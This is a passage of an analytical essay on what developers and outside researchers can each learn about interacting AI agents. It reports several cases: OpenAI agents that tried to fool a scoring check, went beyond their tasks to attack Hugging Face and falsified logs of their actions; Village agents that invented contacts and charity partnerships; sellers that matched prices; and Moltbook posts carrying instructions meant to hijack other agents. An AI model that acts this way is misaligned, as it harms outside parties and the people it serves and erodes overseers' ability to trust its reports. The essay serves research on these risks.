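To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack.

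Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had the private reasoning that showed the agents' motive. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the board's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

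The records also show how the work spread. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' own results but teach the group something.

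A typical outside experiment would have missed all of this. OpenAI found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove most of the incident, and many of them had been stuck on impossible tasks for a long time. In a 40-turn negotiation with an achievable price, no agent gets stuck long enough to look for help. Outsiders had foreseen the general danger; in 2025, Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could acquire goals that no single member had. But outsiders had not predicted these particular conditions, which a researcher needs to know to design a test.

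### Training agents to work for other agents

Developers also know details of training that may explain why agents followed one another. OpenAI trains some of its agents to delegate parts of a task to other agents. Usually, an orchestrator divides the task among subagents. If a subagent is rewarded for doing what the orchestrator asks, training will strengthen its habit of acting on other agents' messages. The subagent may then also act on messages from agents that have no authority over it.

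Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this kind of training played an important role in making its agents defer to others. According to OpenAI's own account, the company searched its training records after the incident and found rare cases of agents that had found ways to collaborate without any tools for communicating. Severe forms of this became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training.

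Suppose the furniture maker's agent tells the hotel's agent that the agreed price is now $130 a chair and that it should confirm the order within six minutes. The hotel's agent may comply if it was trained to take assignments from others, or refuse if its developer trains against manipulation. When the two companies' agents meet, the more deferential one could lose repeatedly, and the loss would not show up when each agent deals with copies of itself.

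A university can measure deference through an API by sending an agent the same instruction many times, sometimes as a message from its principal and sometimes from another agent, and counting how often the agent obeys. It cannot find out whether subagent training caused the result, because that requires a second version of the model trained without subagent training. Developers also publish little about this training. OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the report by Wijk and colleagues. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. Claude agents have also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

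Developers can investigate the cause of an agent's behaviour by changing its training. Anderson says that Anthropic traced the lying and price-fixing by Claude agents in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. So the instruction to maximise the bank balance, which seemed a likely cause, was at most part of the explanation. Andon Labs could discover the behaviour from outside, but it could not have changed Claude's training to find the cause.

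Outsiders can partly study the effects of subagent training with open-weight models. A university could train one copy of a model to carry out an orchestrator's assignments, give another copy the same amount of training on tasks it does alone, and then compare how readily each obeys a stranger's agent. A difference would show that subagent training can produce deference, but not how much of the deference in OpenAI's agents came from it.

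### What Anthropic learned from groups of Claudes

Anthropic's experiments show why it helps to have the newest models. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right.

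The agents that rewrote the same program in three languages also behaved differently depending on the model. Of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most of the episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. A university that had tested only the older models would have reported that agents with conflicting instructions fight, although Anthropic's best model by then usually reached a truce. Greater ability doesn't fully explain the difference, because Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

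In a third experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game, and all the games were bad. Eighty Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by staying out of one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

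Larger groups of agents did not always achieve more per token. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's flaws were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

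Developers had no special advantage in designing most of these tests. One test needs only an ordinary account and a short script. In it, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Outsiders could replace the scripted liar with another company's agent to see whether a Claude agent trusts it too easily.

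Some of the failures seem to come from putting copies of one model together. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. In another test, agents that shared a computer system each tried to get their own jobs accepted by repeating their requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in the world to vary more than these did, partly because they will have different histories.

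If so, tests on copies of one model may exaggerate the danger of agents all doing the same thing at once. They could also exaggerate collusion. Anthropic's sellers matched one another's prices to the penny even after the researchers removed every private channel and left only a public price list. Copies may do this easily because they reason alike. A Claude seller and a Gemini seller might take longer to reach the same price, or might reach it just as quickly because matching a public price is simple. Anthropic's results don't show which, because its groups contained only Claudes.

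### Large groups from a single developer

Every agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their behavior is therefore not direct evidence of how an OpenAI agent would treat a Claude agent on the same board, and adding more OpenAI agents would not have changed that.

The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. These were not 533 independent decisions, because the agents read the same messages and saw one another joining. The correction used earlier for repeated runs of one scenario applies here too. If the correlation between agents' decisions was only 0.1, the 533 decisions carried as much information as

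533 / (1 + 0.1 × 532) ≈ 10

independent ones. (The correlation is invented.) The incident shows beyond doubt that such an attack can happen. It is a poor guide to how often one would happen if OpenAI launched the same agents again.

The agents on the board were also unusual. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be only 6% of them. The other 94% might have been much less willing to join an attack.

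The setting also wasn't a realistic deployment. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' safeguards to measure the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents also lacked the system prompts and automatic reviews that the company uses in its products. Someone who doubts that a university's simulated market resembles a real one has similar reason to doubt that this incident applies to a hotel's purchasing agent.

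The incident does suggest an experiment that outsiders could run. They would give an agent an impossible purchasing task, such as buying four hundred chairs at a price no seller will accept, and let it find a board where other agents propose breaking the hotel's spending rules. In half of the runs, copies of the agent would have written the messages. In the other half, another company's agents would have written them under the same conditions. To detect a difference of 0.1 in how often the agent breaks the rules, the researchers would need

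m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 392

runs in each half. If each run cost half as much as the earlier $5 run with two coding agents, the 784 runs would cost about $2,000.

This would test an agent's first reaction to the board but not the slower change that OpenAI's records show. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Suppose 1,200 agents each wrote 1.5 million tokens (also an invented figure). At $20 per million, the output alone would cost $36,000, and the agents would have to reread much of it many times, which would add to the cost. That would pay for only one group. Comparing mixed groups with same-model groups would require many, so developers have an advantage in experiments of this size.

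### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders did study the attack, because OpenAI let them in. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used free API credit worth about $400,000.

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample couldn't show what share of the agents joined the attack, because it consisted mostly of agents that did. They questioned how OpenAI had built the dataset, and for their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether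 or not they joined the attack. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

They could not question the internal model that had driven the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out the obvious next experiment of putting the same agents back in the same situation and changing one thing at a time.

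OpenAI also set limits on what the investigators could examine and publish. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they disclose that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

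The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR says this could take weeks or months. For now, only OpenAI can investigate the possible link between subagent training and the attack.

The investigation also showed that the records are hard to understand even for people who have them. No one could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The known cases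 were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's staff would face the same difficulties with these records.

### Who inside a company is looking?

The counterargument overlooks that a developer's staff may not know what is on its computers or what their colleagues have found. OpenAI's chronology gives an example. On 12 May, an agent left the first note asking other agents for help. An OpenAI team noticed the message board later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again, and the people on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not realise that the board existed or grasp why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

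Hugging Face, the victim, could see only its own side of the attack, but it gave the first public warning when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on 20 July the company linked it to the intrusion. By then, OpenAI had had evidence for more than two months that agents were communicating without permission.

Individual researchers at a developer may also see much less than the company holds. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that access varies within companies and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. Such an employee would have no advantage over a university researcher in running the chair negotiation, and would have more trouble publishing the results. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications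 in papers. He said this influenced which projects people were willing to start.

This account comes from one anonymous former employee, and OpenAI has since published a long and often embarrassing report on the Hugging Face attack. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion by then. Outsiders can't tell how many smaller incidents developers have recorded and never described.

### The models that outsiders cannot buy

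Developers' clearest advantage is their access to unreleased models, but how much this helps depends on the question being studied. *Model access for third-parties*, a post arguing that safety researchers outside the companies need better access, predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by about three to six months. The lag could be longer if governments slow releases or if developers keep their strongest models for themselves. If progress speeds up, the same lag will also mean a larger difference between public and internal models.

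The lag hardly affects the chair negotiation, because the hotel and the furniture maker cannot buy unreleased models either, so a university can test the same models they use. It matters when researchers want to predict how next year's agents will bargain, or to study agents that work inside a developer. Even the Hugging Face attack was partly the work of a model that OpenAI sells, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts of agents that used the board, although OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

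Outsiders may also get a more restricted version of a model that is on sale. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* noted that, for testing before release, OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, while Apollo Research had no access to Claude Fable without its filters on AI research. Another commenter pointed out that people who study models, unlike those who use them to speed up their work, benefit most from being able to train them further, examine their internal calculations, or write the beginning of a reply and see how the model continues it.

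For research on ordinary commerce, outsiders' lack of access to customers' records may matter more than their lack of access to unreleased models. Anthropic might find in its logs, for example, that purchasing agents often get stuck over delivery dates and rarely over price, and a university could use that finding to decide what to simulate. But developers may not be free to study everything they hold, because of promises such as OpenAI's about its business customers' content. A developer could still publish a list of common situations, with the number of agents, the length of the task and the kind of dispute, without revealing any customer's messages. Outsiders could then base their scenarios on the list instead of inventing them.

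### Evaluators who move in

Developers have begun to promise some outsiders a closer view. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has chosen METR to evaluate its Claude models. The rules were still under discussion in October.

An embedded evaluator could have changed what happened in May or June, when some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages but had not recognised what they meant. With authority to read transcripts and raise an alarm, the evaluator might have asked why agents that were meant to work alone were writing to one another. METR's investigators arrived after the attack and had to reconstruct it. The evaluator would also have needed access to internal tests and training, because someone who saw only models about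 to go on sale would have missed the research model behind most of the attack.

Embedded evaluators will still mostly see one company's agents, especially if the proposed ban on working at two labs at once takes effect. But METR's staff at Anthropic and the evaluators at OpenAI could agree on a common test. Both teams would send their company's agents the same set of instructions from an unfamiliar agent, some harmless and some against the principal's interests, and publish how often the agents obeyed. If Claude agents rarely obeyed and GPT agents often did, outside researchers could predict that GPT agents would follow Claude agents' instructions more often than the reverse, and test this with the released versions.

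## What can outsiders observe that no single developer can?

An evaluator who works inside OpenAI still sees only OpenAI's agents. The hotel's agent runs on an OpenAI model, and the furniture maker's agent runs on a Google DeepMind model. When the two bargain, the records end up in several places. The table shows who could hold each record if both firms use the developers' APIs directly and a marketplace passes on the agents' messages and handles the payment. The last column is for an experimenter who stages the same negotiation and runs both agents.

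| Record | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | The firms | Marketplace | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel's instructions | Yes | No | Hotel only | No | Yes |
| Furniture maker's instructions | No | Yes | Furniture maker only | No | Yes |
| Buying agent's reasoning | Yes | No | Hotel, perhaps as a summary | No | Perhaps as a summary |
| Selling agent's reasoning | No | Yes | Furniture maker, perhaps as a summary | No | Perhaps as a summary |
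| Messages | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Buying agent's tool calls | Yes | No | Hotel only | Only calls to the marketplace | Yes |
| Selling agent's tool calls | No | Yes | Furniture maker only | Only calls to the marketplace | Yes |
| Payment | Only if its agent pays | Only if its agent checks it | Both | Yes | Yes, usually simulated |

Suppose the hotel won't pay more than $90 a chair, the furniture maker won't accept less than $95, and the talks fail. OpenAI can see the offers stall, but it can't tell whether its agent bargained badly or no deal was possible. Google DeepMind has the same problem with its own agent. The experimenter set both limits and therefore knows that no deal was possible.

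A developer may not be free to study its own half of an interaction. OpenAI's promise about business customers' content may restrict what it does with the records, and if the hotel's contract forbids OpenAI from storing the hotel's data, OpenAI may have no records to study. The marketplace's operator can count how often each pair of firms fails to agree, but it doesn't know what either firm wanted. It would have nearly the whole record only if it also hosted both agents, as Microsoft's simulated market does.

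Experimenters have the most complete record, but the deal they record is invented. Two projects from 2025 and 2026 let outsiders watch agents in more natural conditions, though each offered a less complete record or less control than an experiment.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a charity, runs models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek together in the AI Village. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and the agents talk in a group chat. Asterisk reports that the project has grown from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the project cost about $10,000 a month when it had more than 15 agents working four hours each weekday.

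AI Digest writes every agent's instructions and gives the agents nearly identical scaffolds, although the Gemini agents get a few extra reminders. It also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference in competence. Staff usually send one to four steering messages a week. Viewers could write in the chat until August 2025, so later records are better evidence of what the agents do by themselves.

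Other researchers can apply for nearly all of the data if they agree not to train AI systems on it without permission. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memories that agents wrote for themselves, and 1.14 million turns of computer use by 31 agents. The public files leave out the exact prompts each model received, though AI Digest may share these with vetted researchers. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page also advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the data.

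The Village's most useful records are of episodes involving agents from different companies. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents agreed too readily that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. By testing o3 alone, OpenAI could have found that it invents things, but not that other companies' agents would believe it.

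In another episode, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to impose a fictional performance measure on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been working badly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along with it. None of the three developers would have had access to the reasoning of all three agents.

The agents also played a game in which a secret saboteur had to slip a reference to eggs into shared code. According to Asterisk, DeepSeek mistook untidy indentation in GPT-5's code for a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out, although the code contained no reference to eggs. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed to deceive the others, each on its second attempt. A warning about possible cheating could therefore do harm even when no agent cheats well. For example, if the hotel told its agent to expect fraud, the agent might reject an honest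 seller.

AI Digest also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. It found 64 cases, about 0.06% of the summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. That figure badly understates how often agents made false claims. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during two projects, and most of these contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Tekofsky reports that agents often made false claims without stating any intention to deceive. Access to an agent's reasoning gives a developer less of an advantage if the lie doesn't appear in that reasoning.

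### One agent of each kind

The Village has only one persistent copy of most models, and each copy has its own memory. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose record of repeated computer faults led it to attribute its own misplaced clicks to the computer too. Another copy that met fewer faults in its first week might have behaved differently. Comparing Gemini with Claude in the Village therefore means comparing two individual histories as well as two models.

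The same problem affects attempts to help. *Saving Gemini* describes how AI Digest asked the other agents to support Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had become convinced that a hostile intelligence was working against it. The agents could talk to Gemini and, on request, take over its computer. The article calls the result a nine-minute recovery. There was only one Gemini, with no untreated copy for comparison, so nobody can say whether the other companies' agents caused the recovery or whether a single message from a human would have worked as well.

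AI Digest also decides which agents stay in the project. It removed o3 after the model repeatedly spread false information, and dropped Grok 4 because it could not use the tools. These decisions were sensible for a project whose agents were meant to get things done, but they make the remaining group look more cooperative than the agents in a market open to anyone's.

*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* compares OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack with the Village staff's own observations, and argues that much of the behaviour was familiar. The Village's agents had also followed self-appointed leaders, abandoned assigned goals and accepted instructions from other agents without good reason. The staff acknowledge that they picked these parallels with hindsight. Publishing predictions before the next incident would be a stronger test.

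OpenAI's agents often turned to the message board after getting stuck on impossible tasks, but the Village's agents did nothing desperate when told to reduce global poverty. An observer who relied on the Village would probably have been misled into judging impossible tasks fairly safe. The staff suggest that the Village's agents behaved differently because nobody rewards them for success. The goals also differ. An agent asked to reduce poverty can always publish another web page and count it as progress, whereas an agent that must retrieve a particular piece of data has clearly failed if it can't get it.

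### Two million accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. People register agents that run on their own computers or accounts, and the agents post, comment and vote. By February, Moltbook claimed on its home page to have more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of these agents also work as personal assistants or write code, so unlike the Village's agents, they have principals with their own interests.

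The site became famous because agents appeared to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare hostility to humans. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) of Tsinghua University examined whether agents had done this by themselves, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments collected from 55,932 accounts over 14 days.

The method relies on timing. Most agents on Moltbook use software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

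CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Li required at least five posts per account, which gives four gaps between posts. If the gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4 and the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.18, which suggests a timer. If they are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the average is also 4 but the CoV is about 1.44, which suggests a person. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence.

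Only 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li traced six famous episodes to their first posters and found that none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed evidence of human involvement, one resulted from the site's design, and one was mixed.

A security breach provided a way to check whether irregular timing is a sign of human influence. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and every agent needed its owner to log it in again. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that people actively steering their agents came back first, which is consistent with irregular timing being a sign of human influence.

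This check is less reliable if the calculation included the shutdown, because any account that posted both before and after it would have a long gap between posts. For example, an agent that posted exactly every four hours, 20 times before the shutdown and 20 times after it, with a single 44-hour gap in the middle, would have a CoV of about 1.26. Li's rule would class that agent as human-influenced, even though its posting was perfectly regular apart from the shutdown. Calculating each account's CoV separately for the periods before and after the shutdown would remove the problem.

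Other evidence also supports the broader doubt about Moltbook. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed, an average of 88 each. Anyone with an agent's key could post in its name. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) still describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop, which is hard to accept given Li's evidence. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful. It reports that one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes, but states that the study did not verify that the accounts were non-human.

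A few accounts also dominate the data. Li found that four of them wrote 32% of all comments before the site intervened. According to *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), the top 1% of agents produced 47.7% of the content. A study that treats every post as an independent observation may mostly measure the habits of a few owners.

The agents' interactions were less dramatic than the headlines suggested. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and an agent that received a comment almost never commented in return. Most of the site resembled a noticeboard, so it reveals little about how agents bargain.

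Moltbook is more informative about how agents try to influence each other. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study that found that 18.4% of posts urged some action, and Li cites one that found that 2.6% of content contained hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents. No developer could count these from its own records, because the instructions came from agents running on many companies' models. The counts don't measure how many agents obeyed. An agent might read such a post and then send its owner's password to a stranger in an email that no one studying Moltbook would see.

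Outsiders' access to this site also has limits, because they depend on the platform for data instead of on a developer. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports collecting only 3,050 of a planned 10,000 posts, partly because Moltbook restricts how quickly anyone can download them.

### Which model wrote the post?

Moltbook accounts don't reliably reveal which model is behind them, so researchers can't sort conversations into same-model and mixed ones. Asking the agents is unreliable, because owners can tell them what to answer. The text itself may help identify the model. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers, then asked models which developer's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon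 identified the developer correctly for 98% of the texts by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%.

The gap is larger for a conversation, because a researcher has to label both models correctly. If errors are independent, that would happen 96% of the time when both models come from the leading three companies, but at most 12% of the time when both come from the others.

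The mistakes also follow a pattern, since Desai and colleagues found that their identifiers usually took Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Suppose a sample contains 300 posts by Claude and 100 by Kimi, and the identifier recognises 294 of the Claude posts but also labels 80 of the Kimi posts as Claude. (The sample and the 80 are invented.) More than a fifth of the posts labelled Claude would then be Kimi's. Some conversations between Claude and Kimi would look like Claude talking to itself, which would hide the difference a cross-developer study is meant to measure.

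It may be harder to identify which model wrote a Moltbook post than which wrote an essay, because posts can be short, people may have edited them, and each agent follows a file that describes its personality. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a classifier for models that play assigned roles in political analysis. Telling accounts apart is not enough to identify the model. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* reports that a classifier matched posts to the right account 89.6% of the time on Moltbook, against 45.8% on Reddit, but it could have been recognising the owner's instructions rather than the model.

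Developers have an advantage here. OpenAI could in principle search its own logs for the exact text of a post, if its promises to customers allowed it. Moltbook could ask owners to tell it which models their agents use, and have developers confirm a random sample of the answers. Neither method would require anyone to publish the owners' instructions.

The same result complicates controlled experiments that hide the partner's developer from the agents. If Claude Opus 5.5 can recognise GPT's writing when asked, it may also recognise GPT during a negotiation. Researchers should ask the agents at the end of each run to guess who their partner was, and check whether those that guessed correctly behaved differently.

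### From an anecdote to an experiment

In a competition to play the most video games, agents in AI Digest's Village announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored more than they would have alone. AI Digest tested this observation by rerunning the competition without sharing in the chat, and the agents stuck with the first game they found. It also gave single agents some of the Village's goals, and they typically did about as well as the whole group. These were only a few runs, but they are better evidence of the group's effect than months of observation could provide.

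An outside researcher could do the same with o3's contact list to test whether agents more readily accept an invented claim from a copy of themselves or from another company's model. The researcher would use the instructions, memories and recent messages from just before the false claim to rebuild the situation in a closed environment. In half of the runs, a copy of the receiving agent's model would make the claim in its own words, and in the other half, another company's model would. The researcher would keep everything else the same and measure whether the receiving agent acted on the list without checking it.

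Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 runs in each half, as in the message-board experiment. If the two agents made ten calls in total per run, the 784 runs would cost about $200 at the token counts and prices of the earlier $1.04 negotiation. The time needed to reconstruct the scene from incomplete files would be a much bigger obstacle than the cost. The researcher would also need several invented claims besides the contact list, or the finding might apply only to contact lists.

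Asterisk describes a controlled experiment in which researchers put agents into group discussions where others offered persuasive but false evidence. The agents later remembered the falsehoods as facts. It remains unclear how much the effect depends on who developed the persuasive agent.

The researcher should then check the result against records from the field. Before starting the experiment, they could set aside the Village's records from the most recent months. If the experiment suggested that agents trust copies of themselves too much, the researcher would search those records for false claims by Claude agents and compare how often other Claude agents and GPT agents repeated them. Finding the pattern in the records that inspired the experiment would be much weaker evidence.

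Companies retire models, which limits how faithfully anyone can recreate an earlier interaction. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for observing groups of agents over weeks, has released the prompts, settings and logs from a study of several companies' models. It warns that an exact repetition depends on those companies keeping the same versions available, and it names the closest successor to each retired model. If a repetition with successors fails, the original finding may still have been true of the older models. This risk is lower with DeepSeek-V3.2 because anyone can download it.

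Researchers can't rerun Moltbook, but they could set up a private forum with known models, no human posters and agents that wake on a timer, to see whether replies still rarely go beyond the first comment. If replies do go further, human interference or the site's design may explain why they rarely did on Moltbook. The researchers could also plant the kind of hijacking instructions found there and record which companies' agents follow them. This wouldn't expose real passwords, because every password in the forum would be fake.

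### Agents inside ordinary firms

The hotel's real agent probably works with the hotel's purchasing software and contracts, not in a public village or on a social network. Academics can't see it there, and its developer mostly can't either. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that long-term records of firms are scarce, expensive and often restricted for privacy reasons. Several of these researchers work at Microsoft and Google, so even people employed by developers find such data hard to get.

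They responded by simulating an online retailer run by agents, along with its customers and competitors. The researchers can save the simulation at any point and replay it from there with a different decision. A real firm's archive can't show what would have happened if the hotel's agent had waited a day before accepting. But the simulated customers and competitors are models of a market, and only real records could show whether they respond as real ones do.

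A partner firm could list common situations, as a developer might from its logs, and it also knows how each order turned out. A developer's log may stop when the agent confirms an order for chairs, but the hotel that bought them knows whether they arrived and whether they broke.

A firm could also run an experiment that neither a developer nor a university can run alone. It would randomly assign each order to a purchasing agent running on either OpenAI's model or Google DeepMind's. Sellers would face both models, and hotels' preferences for one model could not explain a difference in prices. A hotel that placed four large orders a week would need almost four years to reach 784 orders. Twenty such hotels could do it in ten weeks, but they would need more orders if results varied a lot from hotel to hotel.

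This design would compare the two buying agents in real trade. To measure the effect of mixing companies, the researchers would also need to know which model each seller used. The best partnerships would therefore include firms on both sides of the same deals. If the hotel and the furniture maker both gave a university their instructions and logs, the university would have records from both sides of the negotiation, which neither developer has. Each firm would have to trust the university not to reveal its price limit to the other. The university could earn that trust by waiting until the contract has ended before combining the records.

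The firms can keep their raw records private for some questions. A university could write a program that counts broken promises, let each firm run it on its own computers, and receive only the totals. This protects customers better but makes errors harder to find, so the university should first test the program on invented records and have each firm check a sample by hand.

Buyers make better partners than sellers for research on price-fixing, because buyers pay the higher prices. A hotel chain that suspects two furniture makers' agents of matching prices has good reason to share the quotes it received with researchers. For research on how agents get cheated, the firm that was cheated has the best records but may fear looking foolish, so researchers could offer to report results for a group of firms without naming any of them.

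Firms that volunteer will probably have better-run agents than those that don't, so their failure rates may be lower than the rate across the whole economy. Regulation could widen the sample in a few areas. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require firms that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep the systems' logs. But it won't give researchers a right to read those logs, and an agent that buys chairs wouldn't normally count as high-risk.
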